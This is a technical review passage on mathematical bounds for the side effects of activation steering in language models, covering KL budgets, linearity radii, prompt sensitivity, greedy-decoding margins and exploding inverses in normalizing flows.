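The constant a adds up logit changes over the whole vocabulary, so it has the same weakness as the bound ¼‖d‖². One remedy is to repeat the derivation with the largest change in any single logit. Let b be the largest entry of J(h)v in absolute value, and suppose that no entry of J(h + tv)v differs from its starting value by more than Mt. The same integration limits every logit change to bγ + ½Mγ², and the bound of ½B² from the previous section gives

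KL ≤ ½(bγ + ½Mγ²)².

If each of the 50,000 logits in the earlier example moves by 0.1 at a strength of 1, a is about 22 and b is 0.1. Without curvature, a budget of 0.01 nats allows a strength of 0.009 under the first bound and 1.4 under the second, about 160 times as much.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, go further and weight the logit changes by the model's own probabilities. For a small edit δ, they use the approximation

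KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

Here J is the Jacobian from the edited activation to the final activation, and H is the covariance of the output matrix's rows when tokens are drawn from the model's next-token distribution. To first order, δᵀGδ is then the variance of the logit change, so this extends the previous approximation for small logit changes to an earlier layer. Two edits of equal length can have very different values of δᵀGδ.

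Wang and colleagues use this to choose the direction with the smallest estimated side effects among all edits that have the same first-order effect on a concept. They tested the method on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs" or "running", and compared it with other steering methods at equal changes in the probability of the target form. They measured side effects as the KL divergence over all other tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, this divergence was lower by a median factor of 1.4 to 6.5, depending on the competing method. In two 8-billion-parameter models, the factors were 1.8 to 3.6 at early and middle layers. Against its closest competitor in GPT-2, which adds the average difference between two sets of activations, the method had smaller side effects in only 69% of cases.

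These results suggest that G is a good guide to direction, but the approximation doesn't bound the divergence of larger edits. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 and an edit makes them equally likely, the approximation gives 0.024 nats, because the variance is tiny at the starting probabilities. The true divergence is 0.69 nats, almost 30 times as much. The bound ¼‖d‖² gives 6.0 nats, which is loose but correct. Wang and colleagues steer toward a large change in a series of steps, recomputing G as they go. This keeps the direction up to date, but a proof would still need a bound on the error of each step. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses a second-order expansion around a steering vector to examine how curvature also affects the choice of direction.

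### How far an effect stays proportional

Researchers often treat a steering vector as controlling a concept in proportion to its strength, so that doubling the strength should double the effect. Some control methods also assume this linearity locally. *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, proposes a radius within which the effect should be roughly linear.

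The post measures the effect by the model's next-token loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the first, second and third derivatives of the loss along the steering vector, and let α be the multiplier on the vector. Up to the third order, the loss changes by

g₁α + ½g₂α² + ⅙g₃α³.

The first term is the proportional effect. The radius is the multiplier at which the other two terms, both taken as positive, add up to a chosen fraction τ of the first:

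½|g₂|α² + ⅙|g₃|α³ = τ|g₁|α.

Dividing by α leaves a quadratic equation, whose positive solution is

α* = [−3|g₂| + √(9g₂² + 24τ|g₁||g₃|)] / (2|g₃|).

If g₃ is zero, the radius is 2τ|g₁|/|g₂|. With g₁ = 1, g₂ = 2, g₃ = 6 and the post's default tolerance of τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.37. The post's author notes that the formula is conservative when the quadratic and cubic terms have opposite signs, because they then partly cancel.

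The author also acknowledges that the radius doesn't bound terms beyond the third order. For example, if the loss changes by α + 1000α⁴, g₂ and g₃ are both zero and the radius is infinite, yet the extra term exceeds half of the proportional effect from α = 0.08 onward. Replacing |g₃| with an upper bound on the third derivative along the whole path would turn the formula into a proof. As in Azizi and colleagues' method, the difficult part is establishing that bound. Derivatives at a single activation don't show whether there is a sharp boundary further away.

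The author tested the radius on eight models with between 130 million and 3 billion parameters, including two Mamba models, which aren't transformers. Each model was tested on 120 inputs, using directions found by seven methods and random directions for comparison. For each input and direction, the author compared α* with a measured radius, the largest multiplier at which the effect stayed close to proportional when the model ran with the edit. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 across models, counting only cases with a clear enough measurement.

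So the formula has predictive value, but correlation is the wrong test for a safety margin, because a formula whose values were always ten times too large could still correlate perfectly with the measured radius. It would be more relevant to report how often the measured radius was at least as large as the predicted one.

A multiplier of 1, which adds the direction once, was usually outside the proportional range. Across 43 combinations of model, layer and method, 52% to 100% of inputs failed the proportionality test, with a median of 92%. Similarly, attribution patching, which estimates the effect of an edit from the first derivative alone, captured only 23% to 47% of the actual effect at a multiplier of 1. The failure rates partly depend on how long each method makes its vectors, because doubling a vector's length halves its radius.

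The derivatives can be unreliable. The author left out another non-transformer model, RWKV-7, because its second and third derivatives came out about 1,000 times larger than expected, probably because of how its code computes gradients. Such an error would also distort the estimate of L in a KL budget.

#### Proportional effects and small effects

The radius can show at most that an effect is proportional to the multiplier α, not that it is small. If the loss changes by 1000α, the radius is infinite, but a multiplier of 1 changes the loss by 1,000. If it changes by 0.001α², the radius is zero, but the same multiplier changes the loss by only 0.001. A steeper initial response enlarges the linearity radius but reduces the edit strength that a KL budget allows. The loss also depends on only one token's probability, so it can stay the same while an edit moves probability among the other tokens.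 A failure rate of 92% therefore doesn't mean that 92% of edits caused large or harmful changes.

An unlearning experiment shows the practical difference. The goal was to make a model lose certain dangerous knowledge while keeping its general ability above a required minimum. The standard method, which pushes activations along ten directions with a fixed strength, succeeded. When the author replaced this strength with the linearity radius, the model lost less of the dangerous knowledge and its general ability fell below the minimum at every tolerance tried. The strength that worked was 3.1 times the radius at the loosest tolerance and 53.7 times at the tightest. The next higher strengths in the standard method, at 25 to 430 times the radius, damaged general ability too much.

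The radius did better in a test that steered a chat model toward evil, sycophantic or hallucinating responses, with 15 prompts for each trait. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, strengths based on the radius beat the strongest fixed multiplier on both effect and coherence in 37 of 45 cases. With Mistral-7B, a smaller model, as the judge, they did so in only 21. The comparison is also rather favorable to the radius, since the strongest multiplier is the most likely to make text incoherent.

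The author suggests that steering papers report the radius at two tolerances alongside the steering strength they use. This seems worthwhile because it takes only about three derivative computations per direction and would show readers when not to expect proportional effects, though not how much the model's behavior changes.

### Distances between prompts

The same kind of calculation applies when activations differ because of the wording of a prompt. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, study why language models give different answers to prompts with the same meaning. They compare the activations h₀ and h₁ that two such prompts produce at a layer, and relate the distance between them to the change in the log probability of one chosen next token y, usually the correct answer:

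|ln p(y | h₁) − ln p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ ln p(y | h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

Here ∇ denotes the gradient, the vector of first derivatives with respect to the activation. The right-hand side is the largest change a linear function with this gradient could show over this distance. Liu and Chu obtain it by dropping the remainder of the Taylor expansion, so it is an approximation, although they call it an upper bound. If the gradient changes at a rate of at most M between the two activations, adding ½M‖h₁ − h₀‖² would make it an upper bound, provided everything else the later layers use is the same for both prompts.

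Liu and Chu calculated this quantity for 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates on 500 questions from each of several datasets. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between activations grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank with depth, but the product of the distance and the gradient still increased. They conclude that models are sensitive to wording because they move equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

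The increasing product is weak evidence for this. For a given pair of prompts, the difference in the output is the same no matter which layer is used to calculate the bound. If the bound held at every layer, the smallest value would apply, and larger values in later layers would only be looser limits on the same difference. Liu and Chu also find that, within a model family, models with a higher average bound tend to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The quantity may therefore be useful for comparing models, even though it guarantees nothing about a particular prompt.

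To test the role of distance, they also ran the model on one prompt, replaced its activation at a chosen layer with the one from the other prompt, and let the remaining layers continue. This reduces the distance at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B, on a set of science questions, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without the replacement, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the activation a quarter of the way through the model lowered the difference to 1.66, replacing it halfway through lowered it to 1.06, and replacing it three quarters of the way through lowered it to 0.73. The difference fell in all 11 models, and it fell more with later replacements.

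Liu and Chu take this as confirmation that the distance between activations causes prompt sensitivity. The experiment does show that the replaced activations carry much of the difference between the prompts, but it also shows that the inequality can fail badly as a guarantee. After the earliest replacement, the distance was zero, which made the right-hand side zero, but the probabilities still differed by a factor of about 5.

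The remaining difference presumably comes from other token positions. If the replacement had covered every position, both runs would have continued from the same activations and given the same probabilities. Attention blocks after the replacement can still read the original prompt's activations at those other positions, and a later replacement leaves fewer such blocks, so the effect of depth would appear even if distance had no special role. A more direct test would be to move the activation only part of the way toward the other prompt's activation and check whether the difference in the output shrinks in proportion.

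## From the next token to a whole output

The KL budgets discussed so far cover one token, but whether a reply is correct, polite or a refusal usually depends on many tokens. A standard identity extends a one-token limit to a whole reply, but the resulting limit grows with the reply's length and holds only if the one-token limit holds in many more situations than anyone can measure.

### The chain rule

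Let P be the original model's distribution over whole outputs and Q the edited model's. Both models write one token at a time, so the probability of an output is the product of its next-token probabilities, and the logarithm of the ratio P/Q is a sum:

ln [P(y)/Q(y)] = Σ_t ln [P(y_t | y_<t) / Q(y_t | y_<t)].

Here y_<t is the prefix, meaning all tokens before position t. Averaged over outputs from P, the left side is KL(P‖Q). On the right, averaging over the next token after a fixed prefix gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Therefore

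KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t E[KL(P(· | y_<t) ‖ Q(· | y_<t))], with prefixes drawn from P.

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) applies the same steps to texts of fixed length. If the next-token divergence is at most ε after every prefix, the divergence over T tokens is at most Tε. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) gives the version for outputs of random length, where the expected length replaces T.

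With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 tokens, the limit on KL divergence is 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful limit on total variation, and the sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality limits it only to √(1 − e^(−KL)), or 0.99998. Large changes can actually occur within this limit. Suppose a model makes 1,000 independent choices between two equally likely words, and an edit raises the probability of one word to 57%. Each choice contributes 0.0099 nats. If a behavior is defined as using that word more than 535 times, it occurs in about 1% of the original model's outputs and about 99% of the edited model's, although the word's average share rises by only 7 percentage points.

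Pinsker's inequality guarantees a total variation of at most 0.1 only if the KL divergence over the whole output is at most 0.02 nats, or 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token for 1,000 tokens. The logit change at each step must then have a length below about 0.009.

The budget of 0.001 nats that Azizi and colleagues set for one token is 50 times larger. Their inequality limits the divergence in both directions, so we can use the average length of either the original or the steered outputs. The steered outputs are shorter, averaging 1,543 to 2,353 tokens on MATH500, depending on the model. If the budget held after every prefix, the divergence over a whole output would be at most 1.5 to 2.4 nats. Pinsker's inequality would then limit total variation to 0.88 for the model with the shortest outputs and be vacuous for the other two.

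Steering can also make outputs longer. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method for making replies more compassionate increased their length from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at high steering strengths. That nearly triples the limit on KL(Q‖P), which depends on the length of the edited model's outputs, but doesn't change the limit on KL(P‖Q).

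### Why "after every prefix" is demanding

The chain rule needs only an average over prefixes, but that average usually can't be computed, so a proof has to hold for the worst prefix instead. The proof also has to account for earlier edits, because steering methods often edit every generated token and later tokens attend to the edited ones. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) warn in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* that small changes can compound this way.

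If each edit has length s, the edits at n positions have a combined length of s√n. With a Lipschitz constant L for everything after the edit, the divergence at the nth token is at most ¼L²s²n. Summing over T tokens gives about ⅛L²s²T², so the bound on total divergence grows with the square of the output's length. For L = 10 and 1,000 tokens, the bound guarantees a total of at most 0.02 nats only if each edit is no longer than about 0.00004. This assumes that L stays the same as the text gets longer, but the known Lipschitz bounds for attention grow with √n. Measuring an edit by the largest change at any one position, as Emadi does, avoids the growth with n but still leaves an enormous constant.

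Belitsky and colleagues propose editing only once, before generation starts. Their method changes the vectors that a transformer stores at one position of the prompt, which later tokens use to attend to that position. This avoids adding a new edit at each step, but every later token can still attend to the changed vectors, so each can still add to the divergence. Belitsky and colleagues argue that their method eliminates the compounding, but their experiments compare accuracy on reasoning tasks and don't measure the divergence.

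The effects of edits made just before the final matrix are much easier to bound. No later token attends to these edits, so they affect the rest of the output only through the tokens the model generates. If the matrix stretches distances by at most σ, then for every prompt the divergence for the whole output is provably at most ¼σ² times the sum of the squared edit lengths.

A method can also enforce a limit while the model runs. At each token, *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) tries several steering strengths and picks the largest one that keeps the next-token divergence below a threshold. If the divergence stays below the threshold after every prefix, the chain rule bounds the divergence of the whole output without a Lipschitz constant. But each divergence must be measured against a model with no edits at any position, or it will leave out the effect of earlier edits. Against that model,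 even a strength of zero at the current token might exceed the threshold, because earlier edits still act through attention.

### Measured divergence over whole responses

Entesari and colleagues added up the per-token divergences for edits made just before the final matrix. They tested a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 100 prompts, with responses of up to 512 tokens, and optimized the edits to raise a reward model's score. The table compares their method, which penalizes the variance of the logit change, with several alternatives. The reward shown is the best found during the search.

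| Method | Length of edit | Summed KL (nats) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance penalty | 340 | 47.5 | 9.60 |
| AISP, an earlier steering method | 2,632 | 303.9 | 9.28 |
| No penalty | 475 | 162.2 | 9.31 |
| Direct KL penalty | 459 | 120.1 | 8.49 |
| Penalty on edit length | 48 | 0.92 | 8.39 |
| Best of 256 unedited responses | – | – | 8.89 |

Only the penalty on edit length kept the sum below 2 nats, and it earned a lower reward than choosing the best of 256 unedited responses. The bound proved above is also very loose here. Even if σ were only 1, it would allow more than 500 nats for an edit of length 48, compared with the 0.92 measured.

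Entesari and colleagues point out that these sums don't quite equal the divergence between whole outputs. They measured KL(Q‖P), the divergence from the edited to the original model, at each token, but on prefixes generated by the original model. For this direction, the chain rule requires prefixes from the edited model. Measuring KL(P‖Q) on the same prefixes would have given an unbiased estimate of a whole-output divergence.

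Another approach is to compare the texts themselves. Adding suitable random noise to each logit and picking the token with the highest total is equivalent to sampling from the softmax probabilities. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) use the same noise with and without an intervention, so that any difference between the texts comes from the intervention. They had language models continue the openings of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. The most precise intervention, which edits the weights so that the model places the Louvre in Rome, changed 10–15% of the text by edit distance, although the sentences had nothing to do with the Louvre. Two steering methods changed more. Ravfogel and colleagues attribute this to small differences in token choice that accumulate quickly, but they don't report how the difference grows from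 token to token.

The chain rule also applies to agents, which alternate between writing text and receiving results from tools. If the tools respond the same way to the same history, their probabilities cancel in the ratio P/Q and only the model's tokens count. A task with 50 steps of 200 tokens has 10,000 tokens, so even a limit of 0.001 nats per token allows a total divergence of 10 nats. There is little direct evidence on steered agents. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) reports a preliminary test, on five questions, of steering to make the number of steps an agent takes more consistent. The variation fell by about half on two questions, but it stayed the same or rose slightly on the other three. The test didn't measure divergence per token.

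### Greedy decoding and the margin condition

Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so a tiny change in probabilities can change the output completely. If an edit moves the probabilities of two tokens from (0.501, 0.499) to (0.499, 0.501), the KL divergence is only 0.000008 nats, but the model now always picks the second token instead of the first.

What matters is the lead of the top token a over every other token b. If the logits change by d, this lead changes by d_b − d_a at most in the unfavorable direction, and

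|d_a − d_b| ≤ √2 · √(d_a² + d_b²) ≤ √2 · ‖d‖.

The choice therefore can't change if the top logit leads the runner-up by more than √2‖d‖. The factor √2 can't be smaller, because the change may consist entirely of lowering a and raising b by equal amounts. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) apply this condition to image classifiers with a Lipschitz constant L, where it guarantees that no edit shorter than the lead divided by √2·L changes the prediction. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review, emphasizes that a large lead guarantees nothing unless L is known and small. For an ordinarily trained classifier, the estimates by Tsuzuku and colleagues imply that the guaranteed length was about 1/80 the length of the shortest edit they found that changed the prediction. Most of this gap came from overestimating L.

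Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, also show that the choice is safe if the lead exceeds twice the largest change in any single logit. In the earlier example with 50,000 logits that each move by 0.1, this condition requires a lead of 0.2, while the condition based on length requires 32.

If the margin condition holds at every step of the original output, the whole output stays the same. The first token doesn't change, so the second step starts from the same prefix, and so on. Unlike the chain rule, this argument involves only the prefixes of one output and doesn't add up per-step changes over its length. The logit change at each step still has to include the effect of all earlier edits, and the guarantee fails if the top two logits are too close at even one step.

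Studies of rounding errors show that near-ties between the top two tokens are common. Du and colleagues ran the same models with two 16-bit number formats, which round differently. Depending on the model and task, 49–100% of prompts gave different outputs. In one set of 100 math problems, 59 outputs differed, and the median lead at the first differing token was about 0.00001, compared with 5.9 at matched steps in outputs that agreed. At most steps, the lead is larger than in these near-ties. *MarginGate* (2026) made outputs of Llama-3.1-8B identical despite rounding differences by rechecking only the 19% of steps with the smallest leads. But if each token has a 0.1% chance of changing, independently of the others, a 1,000-token output has a 63% chance of at least one change. Training can widen the leads somewhat. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty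 reduced the share of differing outputs from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

Du and colleagues found that switching number formats, which changes how values are rounded, shifted the logits of a model with 1.1 billion parameters by a vector of length about 4.6. That is some 70 times the length that the bound ¼‖d‖² allows for a KL budget of 0.001 nats, so an edit that meets this limit may have a smaller effect than the choice of number format.

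Different texts can still produce the same behavior. When Du and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter model write programs, only 26% of the texts were identical in both formats, but 98% of the programs had the same test outcome. Average accuracy can also hide changes in behavior. On math problems, 19% of the same model's answers switched between right and wrong when the format changed, but the switches mostly cancelled out, so accuracy differed by only one percentage point.

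### Behavior scored as yes or no

Whether a reply counts as a refusal is a yes-or-no question, and the first few words often determine the answer. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) therefore steer only the prompt and the first generated token. In Qwen3-VL, this raised the refusal rate from 14.2% to 78.5% for unsafe images and from 0.1% to 2.2% for safe ones.

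Suppose the first token alone decides whether the model refuses or complies, and the logit of the token that starts a refusal leads by 0.1. If an edit makes it trail by 0.1 instead, a model using greedy decoding goes from always refusing this prompt to never refusing it. With sampling, the probability of refusal only falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. Each sampled reply still either refuses or complies, but the probability of refusal changes gradually, so a guarantee remains possible.

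The simplest guarantee is a limit on the total variation between the distributions of whole outputs. For rare behaviors, the data-processing inequality, which *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) states alongside the chain rule, is more informative. It implies that labeling outputs can't increase the KL divergence between their distributions. If a behavior has a probability of 1% and KL(P‖Q) is at most 0.02 nats, an edit can raise that probability to at most 4.4%, whereas Pinsker's inequality would allow 11%. If the limit is 10 nats instead, the probability of refusal could fall from 99% to 0.004%.

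If a behavior depends only on the first k tokens, only the divergence on those tokens needs to be limited. For example, if the first 10 tokens settle whether a reply is a refusal, a limit of 0.001 nats per token keeps the change in the probability of refusal below 7.1 percentage points, however long the reply is. But this limit may be hardest to meet on the early tokens. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors meant to make models more helpful or produce a certain format, and found that the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. They argue that this makes models less likely to begin with a refusal, including when they should refuse. A limit on the average divergence over the whole reply can still allow such a shift. In a reply of 1,000 tokens, an average of 0.001 nats allows 1 nat on the first token, which is enough to lower the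 probability of refusal from 90% to 24%.

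## Normalizing flows and exploding inverses

An image generator turns a latent code into a whole image at once, so edits to the code don't build up from token to token. A guarantee only has to limit how far the image moves when the code moves by a given distance. A normalizing flow consists of invertible steps, so each image has exactly one code, but an invertible map can still stretch distances by any factor. For example, the map x = z + z³ is invertible, and its slope, 1 + 3z², has no upper limit.

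Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, showed that widely used flows have this problem. In training, the forward map F turns an image x into a code z = F(x). Generation runs the inverse, x = F⁻¹(z). An edit δ to the code therefore changes the image from F⁻¹(z) to F⁻¹(z + δ), so the relevant Lipschitz constant is that of F⁻¹. If F shrinks some direction by a factor of 1,000, generation stretches it by the same factor. More generally, generation stretches small edits by up to 1/σ, where σ is the smallest singular value of F's Jacobian. Behrmann and colleagues call an inverse exploding when 1/σ can become arbitrarily large.

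A bi-Lipschitz map cannot have an exploding inverse. If F multiplies every distance by at least μ, its inverse multiplies distances by at most 1/μ, and the values of μ multiply when blocks are composed, as Wang, Dvijotham and Manchester (2024) point out in *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Łojasiewicz Networks*. The Lipschitz constant of F itself matters for a different problem. In *Multi-Scale Architectures Matter*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2022) made an almost invisible change to an image that altered its likelihood under a flow so much that flow-based compression no longer saved any space.

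### Additive and affine coupling blocks

Many flows, including the image generator Glow, consist of coupling blocks. Each block splits its input into two parts, passes the first part on unchanged, and uses it to modify the second. An additive block computes

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁),

where t is an ordinary neural network. Inverting the block is easy because x₁ is still available as y₁, so x₂ = y₂ − t(y₁). The network t doesn't have to be invertible. Between blocks, the model swaps or mixes the entries so that all of them eventually change.

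An affine block also rescales the second part:

y₂ = x₂ · g(s(x₁)) + t(x₁), with the inverse x₂ = (y₂ − t(y₁)) / g(s(y₁)).

Multiplication and division work entry by entry. Here s is another network, and g is a function that is never zero, such as the exponential or the sigmoid (whose values lie between 0 and 1). Generation divides by the scale g(s(y₁)), so a scale close to zero stretches edits by a large factor.

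Affine blocks fit data slightly better than additive ones. Xia and colleagues report 3.39 bits per dimension for Glow with affine blocks and 3.42 with additive blocks. Bits per dimension is the average number of bits the model needs to encode one color value of a pixel, so lower is better.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 2 of Behrmann and colleagues compares an additive and an affine block with the same t, assuming that t, s and g are Lipschitz continuous, continuously differentiable and not constant. The additive block and its inverse both have global Lipschitz constants, while the affine block and its inverse have only local ones, which hold while the inputs stay within a limited range. The theorem also states that the affine block has larger bounds, but these are upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants, not the constants themselves.

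The additive block, like a transformer block that adds its output to its input, stretches distances by at most a factor of 1 + Lip(t), where Lip(t) is the Lipschitz constant of t. The inverse only replaces t with −t, so it has the same bound.

For the affine block, the inverse divides y₂ by a scale that depends on y₁, so a small change in y₁ moves x₂ by an amount proportional to y₂, and y₂ has no upper limit. For example, if t = 0, s(y₁) = y₁ and g is a sigmoid, then x₂ = y₂(1 + e^(−y₁)). At y₁ = 0, the slope of x₂ with respect to y₁ is −y₂, so if y₂ = 100, an edit of 0.01 to y₁ moves x₂ by about 1. At y₁ = −10, the scale is tiny, and an edit to y₂ moves x₂ by about 22,000 times the size of the edit.

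One remedy is to restrict the scale to values between 0.5 and 1, so that dividing by it can at most double an edit. But the slope with respect to y₁ still grows in proportion to y₂. In the same example with y₂ = 100, it is still about 22 at y₁ = 0. With the restricted scale, Behrmann and colleagues' formula for the local bound limits the stretching to a factor of 6 per block if all entries of the block's output and of t lie between −4 and 4, and s and t have Lipschitz constants of 1. Extending this bound to a whole flow would require proving that the entries stay in that range at every block.

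Additive blocks guarantee a global limit on stretching, but as in transformers, that limit can be too large to be useful. Suppose ten additive blocks all use t(x) = x and alternate which half they change. The theorem's bound on the stretching factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the true factor is 123. With 96 such blocks, the true factor is about 10²⁰.

### How small scales multiply

Behrmann and colleagues illustrate the effect with the two-number input (1, 1). In their affine example, each block leaves the first number unchanged and turns the second, x₂, into 0.1x₂ + 0.123456789. Ten blocks shrink any difference in x₂ by a factor of 10¹⁰, so generation stretches it by the same factor. An edit of 10⁻⁶ to the second entry of the code moves the output by 10⁴, while the same edit to the first entry moves it by 10⁻⁶.

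Rounding alone can ruin the reconstruction. After ten blocks, the second entry of the code is about 0.137, where neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ apart. Rounding can shift the entry by half that gap, and generation turns this shift into an error of up to 75 in a number that started as 1. The additive version has only small rounding errors.

The scale in this example is constant, so the theorem doesn't apply. The inverse does have a global Lipschitz constant, but it is 10¹⁰.

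### Failures in trained models

Behrmann and colleagues tested trained flows by turning images into codes and back, then measuring how much the reconstructions differed from the originals. They used two published models, Glow and Residual Flow, both trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Residual Flow's blocks limit stretching in both directions by design. They took 10,000 images from each dataset other than CIFAR-10.

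| Images | Glow, infinite error | Glow, mean error otherwise | Residual Flow, mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| tinyImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Three kinds of synthetic noise | 100% | – | 0.002–0.017 |

Residual Flow never produced an infinite error. On CIFAR-10 it was less accurate than Glow, probably because it computes its inverse by repeated approximation. In another experiment, Behrmann and colleagues traced its remaining errors to stopping this process too early.

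Glow failed on unfamiliar images, but two further experiments found failures closer to the training data, which are more relevant to someone who edits codes of ordinary images. In the first, Behrmann and colleagues drew random codes, as a user of the generator would, and decoded them with an affine flow that they were training on celebrity faces. Several of the resulting images contained pixels for which the calculation had no valid result.

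In the second, they searched for small changes to an image that most increased the reconstruction error. They kept each change within the range of the random noise added to every pixel when training on these faces, which is smaller than one step of the color scale. The resulting images looked the same as the originals and were valid training inputs, but the affine flow returned undefined values. So did an affine flow with scales restricted to between 0.5 and 1, although it had been stable on random codes in a separate test on CIFAR-10. A model can therefore pass a test on typical inputs and still fail badly on inputs very close to them.

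Hong, Park and Chun (2022), in *On the Robustness of Normalizing Flows for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, found similar failures in flows that restore images. These flows generate a sharp or bright image from a random code and a blurry or dark input image. They drew ten random codes for each input image. One flow that sharpens images produced infinite pixel values for 2% of inputs similar to its training data and for 30% of more unusual ones. A flow that brightens dark photographs did so for 20% of inputs on one dataset and 22% on another.

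They attribute the failures to how training sets the scale. On familiar inputs, training pushes the scale toward its upper limit, which is 1 in these models, so generation, which divides by the scale, hardly stretches anything. On unfamiliar inputs, nothing keeps the scale near 1, and generation may divide by a very small number. In a small two-dimensional flow, the variance of the intermediate values jumped more than 10,000-fold at a single block when the input was unfamiliar.

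Keeping the scale above 0.1 removed the infinite pixels from the sharpening flow, but visible errors remained. In the brightening flow, the share of inputs with infinite pixels stayed at 20% on one dataset and fell from 22% to 13% on the other. This is unsurprising, since ten blocks with a scale of 0.1 still allow amplification by a factor of 10¹⁰. Hong and colleagues eliminated infinite pixels in both flows by replacing the affine formula with a curve whose slope is 1 for large inputs, which roughly doubled the training time.

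### Why training stabilizes the map only near the data

Flows learn by maximizing the likelihood of the training images,

ln p(x) = ln p_Z(F(x)) + Σ ln σ_i(x),

where p_Z is the density of the codes, usually a standard normal distribution, and σ_i(x) are the singular values of F's Jacobian at x. The second term rewards large singular values. Because the logarithm is steepest near zero, it gains most from raising the smallest ones, which are the ones that make the inverse explode. The first term equals −½‖F(x)‖² plus a constant, so it keeps codes short and prevents F from stretching too much.

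In one dimension, the two terms balance exactly. If the data have mean zero and standard deviation s, and F(x) = ax, the average log likelihood is ln a − ½a²s² plus a constant. This is largest at a = 1/s, so generation multiplies codes by s, which matches the spread of the data.

This pressure acts only at training images. Elsewhere, the singular values can approach zero without changing the likelihood. Even at a training image, a single tiny singular value reduces the log-likelihood only slightly. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, lowering one singular value from 1 to 10⁻¹² reduces it by about 40 bits per image, or 0.013 bits per dimension, which is less than half the difference between additive and affine Glow.

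Models that don't maximize likelihood lack even this protection. Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible networks to classify CIFAR-10 images. An affine network reached 89.07% accuracy, but its smallest singular value was 1.9 × 10⁻¹², so its inverse stretches some edits by a factor of about 5 × 10¹¹. A comparable additive network had a smallest singular value of 0.061, for a factor of 16. But additive flows also had exploding inverses when Behrmann and colleagues trained them only to generate images that a second network couldn't distinguish from real ones.

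#### Penalizing sensitivity during training

Behrmann and colleagues propose a penalty that measures stretching directly. At a training image x, the method picks a random direction v of length 1, takes a small step ε along it, and adds

‖F(x) − F(x + εv)‖ / ε

to the training loss. It does the same for the inverse at the code F(x). The step size was 0.1, because subtracting two nearly equal outputs would otherwise magnify rounding errors. Applying the penalty at every training step tripled the training time, but applying it at every tenth step added only 26% and stabilized the network about as well.

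In the affine classifier, the penalty raised the smallest singular value to 0.096, which lowered the largest stretching factor of the inverse to about 10. Accuracy was 89.47%, slightly higher than before. Adding the likelihood to the classifier's loss with a very small weight also worked, with a smallest singular value of 0.035 and an accuracy of 89.71%. With a weight 100 times as large, accuracy fell to 83.28%.

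The penalty doesn't produce a certificate because it tests one random direction at a time and only at training images. With 3,072 dimensions, a single direction that the inverse stretches by a factor of a million raises the root-mean-square stretching of random directions to about 18,000, which the penalty will detect, but a factor of 100 adds only about 1.8, which is hard to tell from ordinary stretching.

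### From rounding errors to deliberate edits

Most of these experiments measured rounding errors and did not test deliberate edits, but a rounding error acts like an edit. If the computer stores z + δ instead of the exact code z, the reconstruction moves by at most Lip(F⁻¹)‖δ‖ plus the rounding error of the inverse calculation. Behrmann and colleagues note, however, that the size of δ is hard to determine in a deep network, so one can't calculate a stretching factor from the reconstruction error. An infinite error shows only that some number became too large to store during the calculation.

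We therefore can't infer from the experiments how often an edit of, say, 1% of a code's length would damage an image. Rounding errors point in arbitrary directions, while a latent refinement such as Peng and Gao's moves codes toward those of real images, where training has probably kept the inverse stable. The theorem and the failures do show that invertibility alone doesn't limit how far an edit can move the output. A distance guarantee for an affine flow needs a region that the edited codes provably stay in and a bound on the inverse within that region. Guarantees about probabilities are less fragile, because an invertible map leaves the total variation and the KL divergence between two distributions of codes unchanged.

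### Flow matching and diffusion generators

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX use flow matching instead of coupling blocks. A network gives a velocity v(x, t) at each point x and time t, and the generator moves the code along this velocity from random noise to an image. Diffusion models can generate images in the same way. If v has a Lipschitz constant L with respect to x, two codes at distance D move apart at a speed of at most L · D. Over one unit of time, their distance therefore grows by at most a factor of e^L, and the same limit applies when the generator runs backwards.

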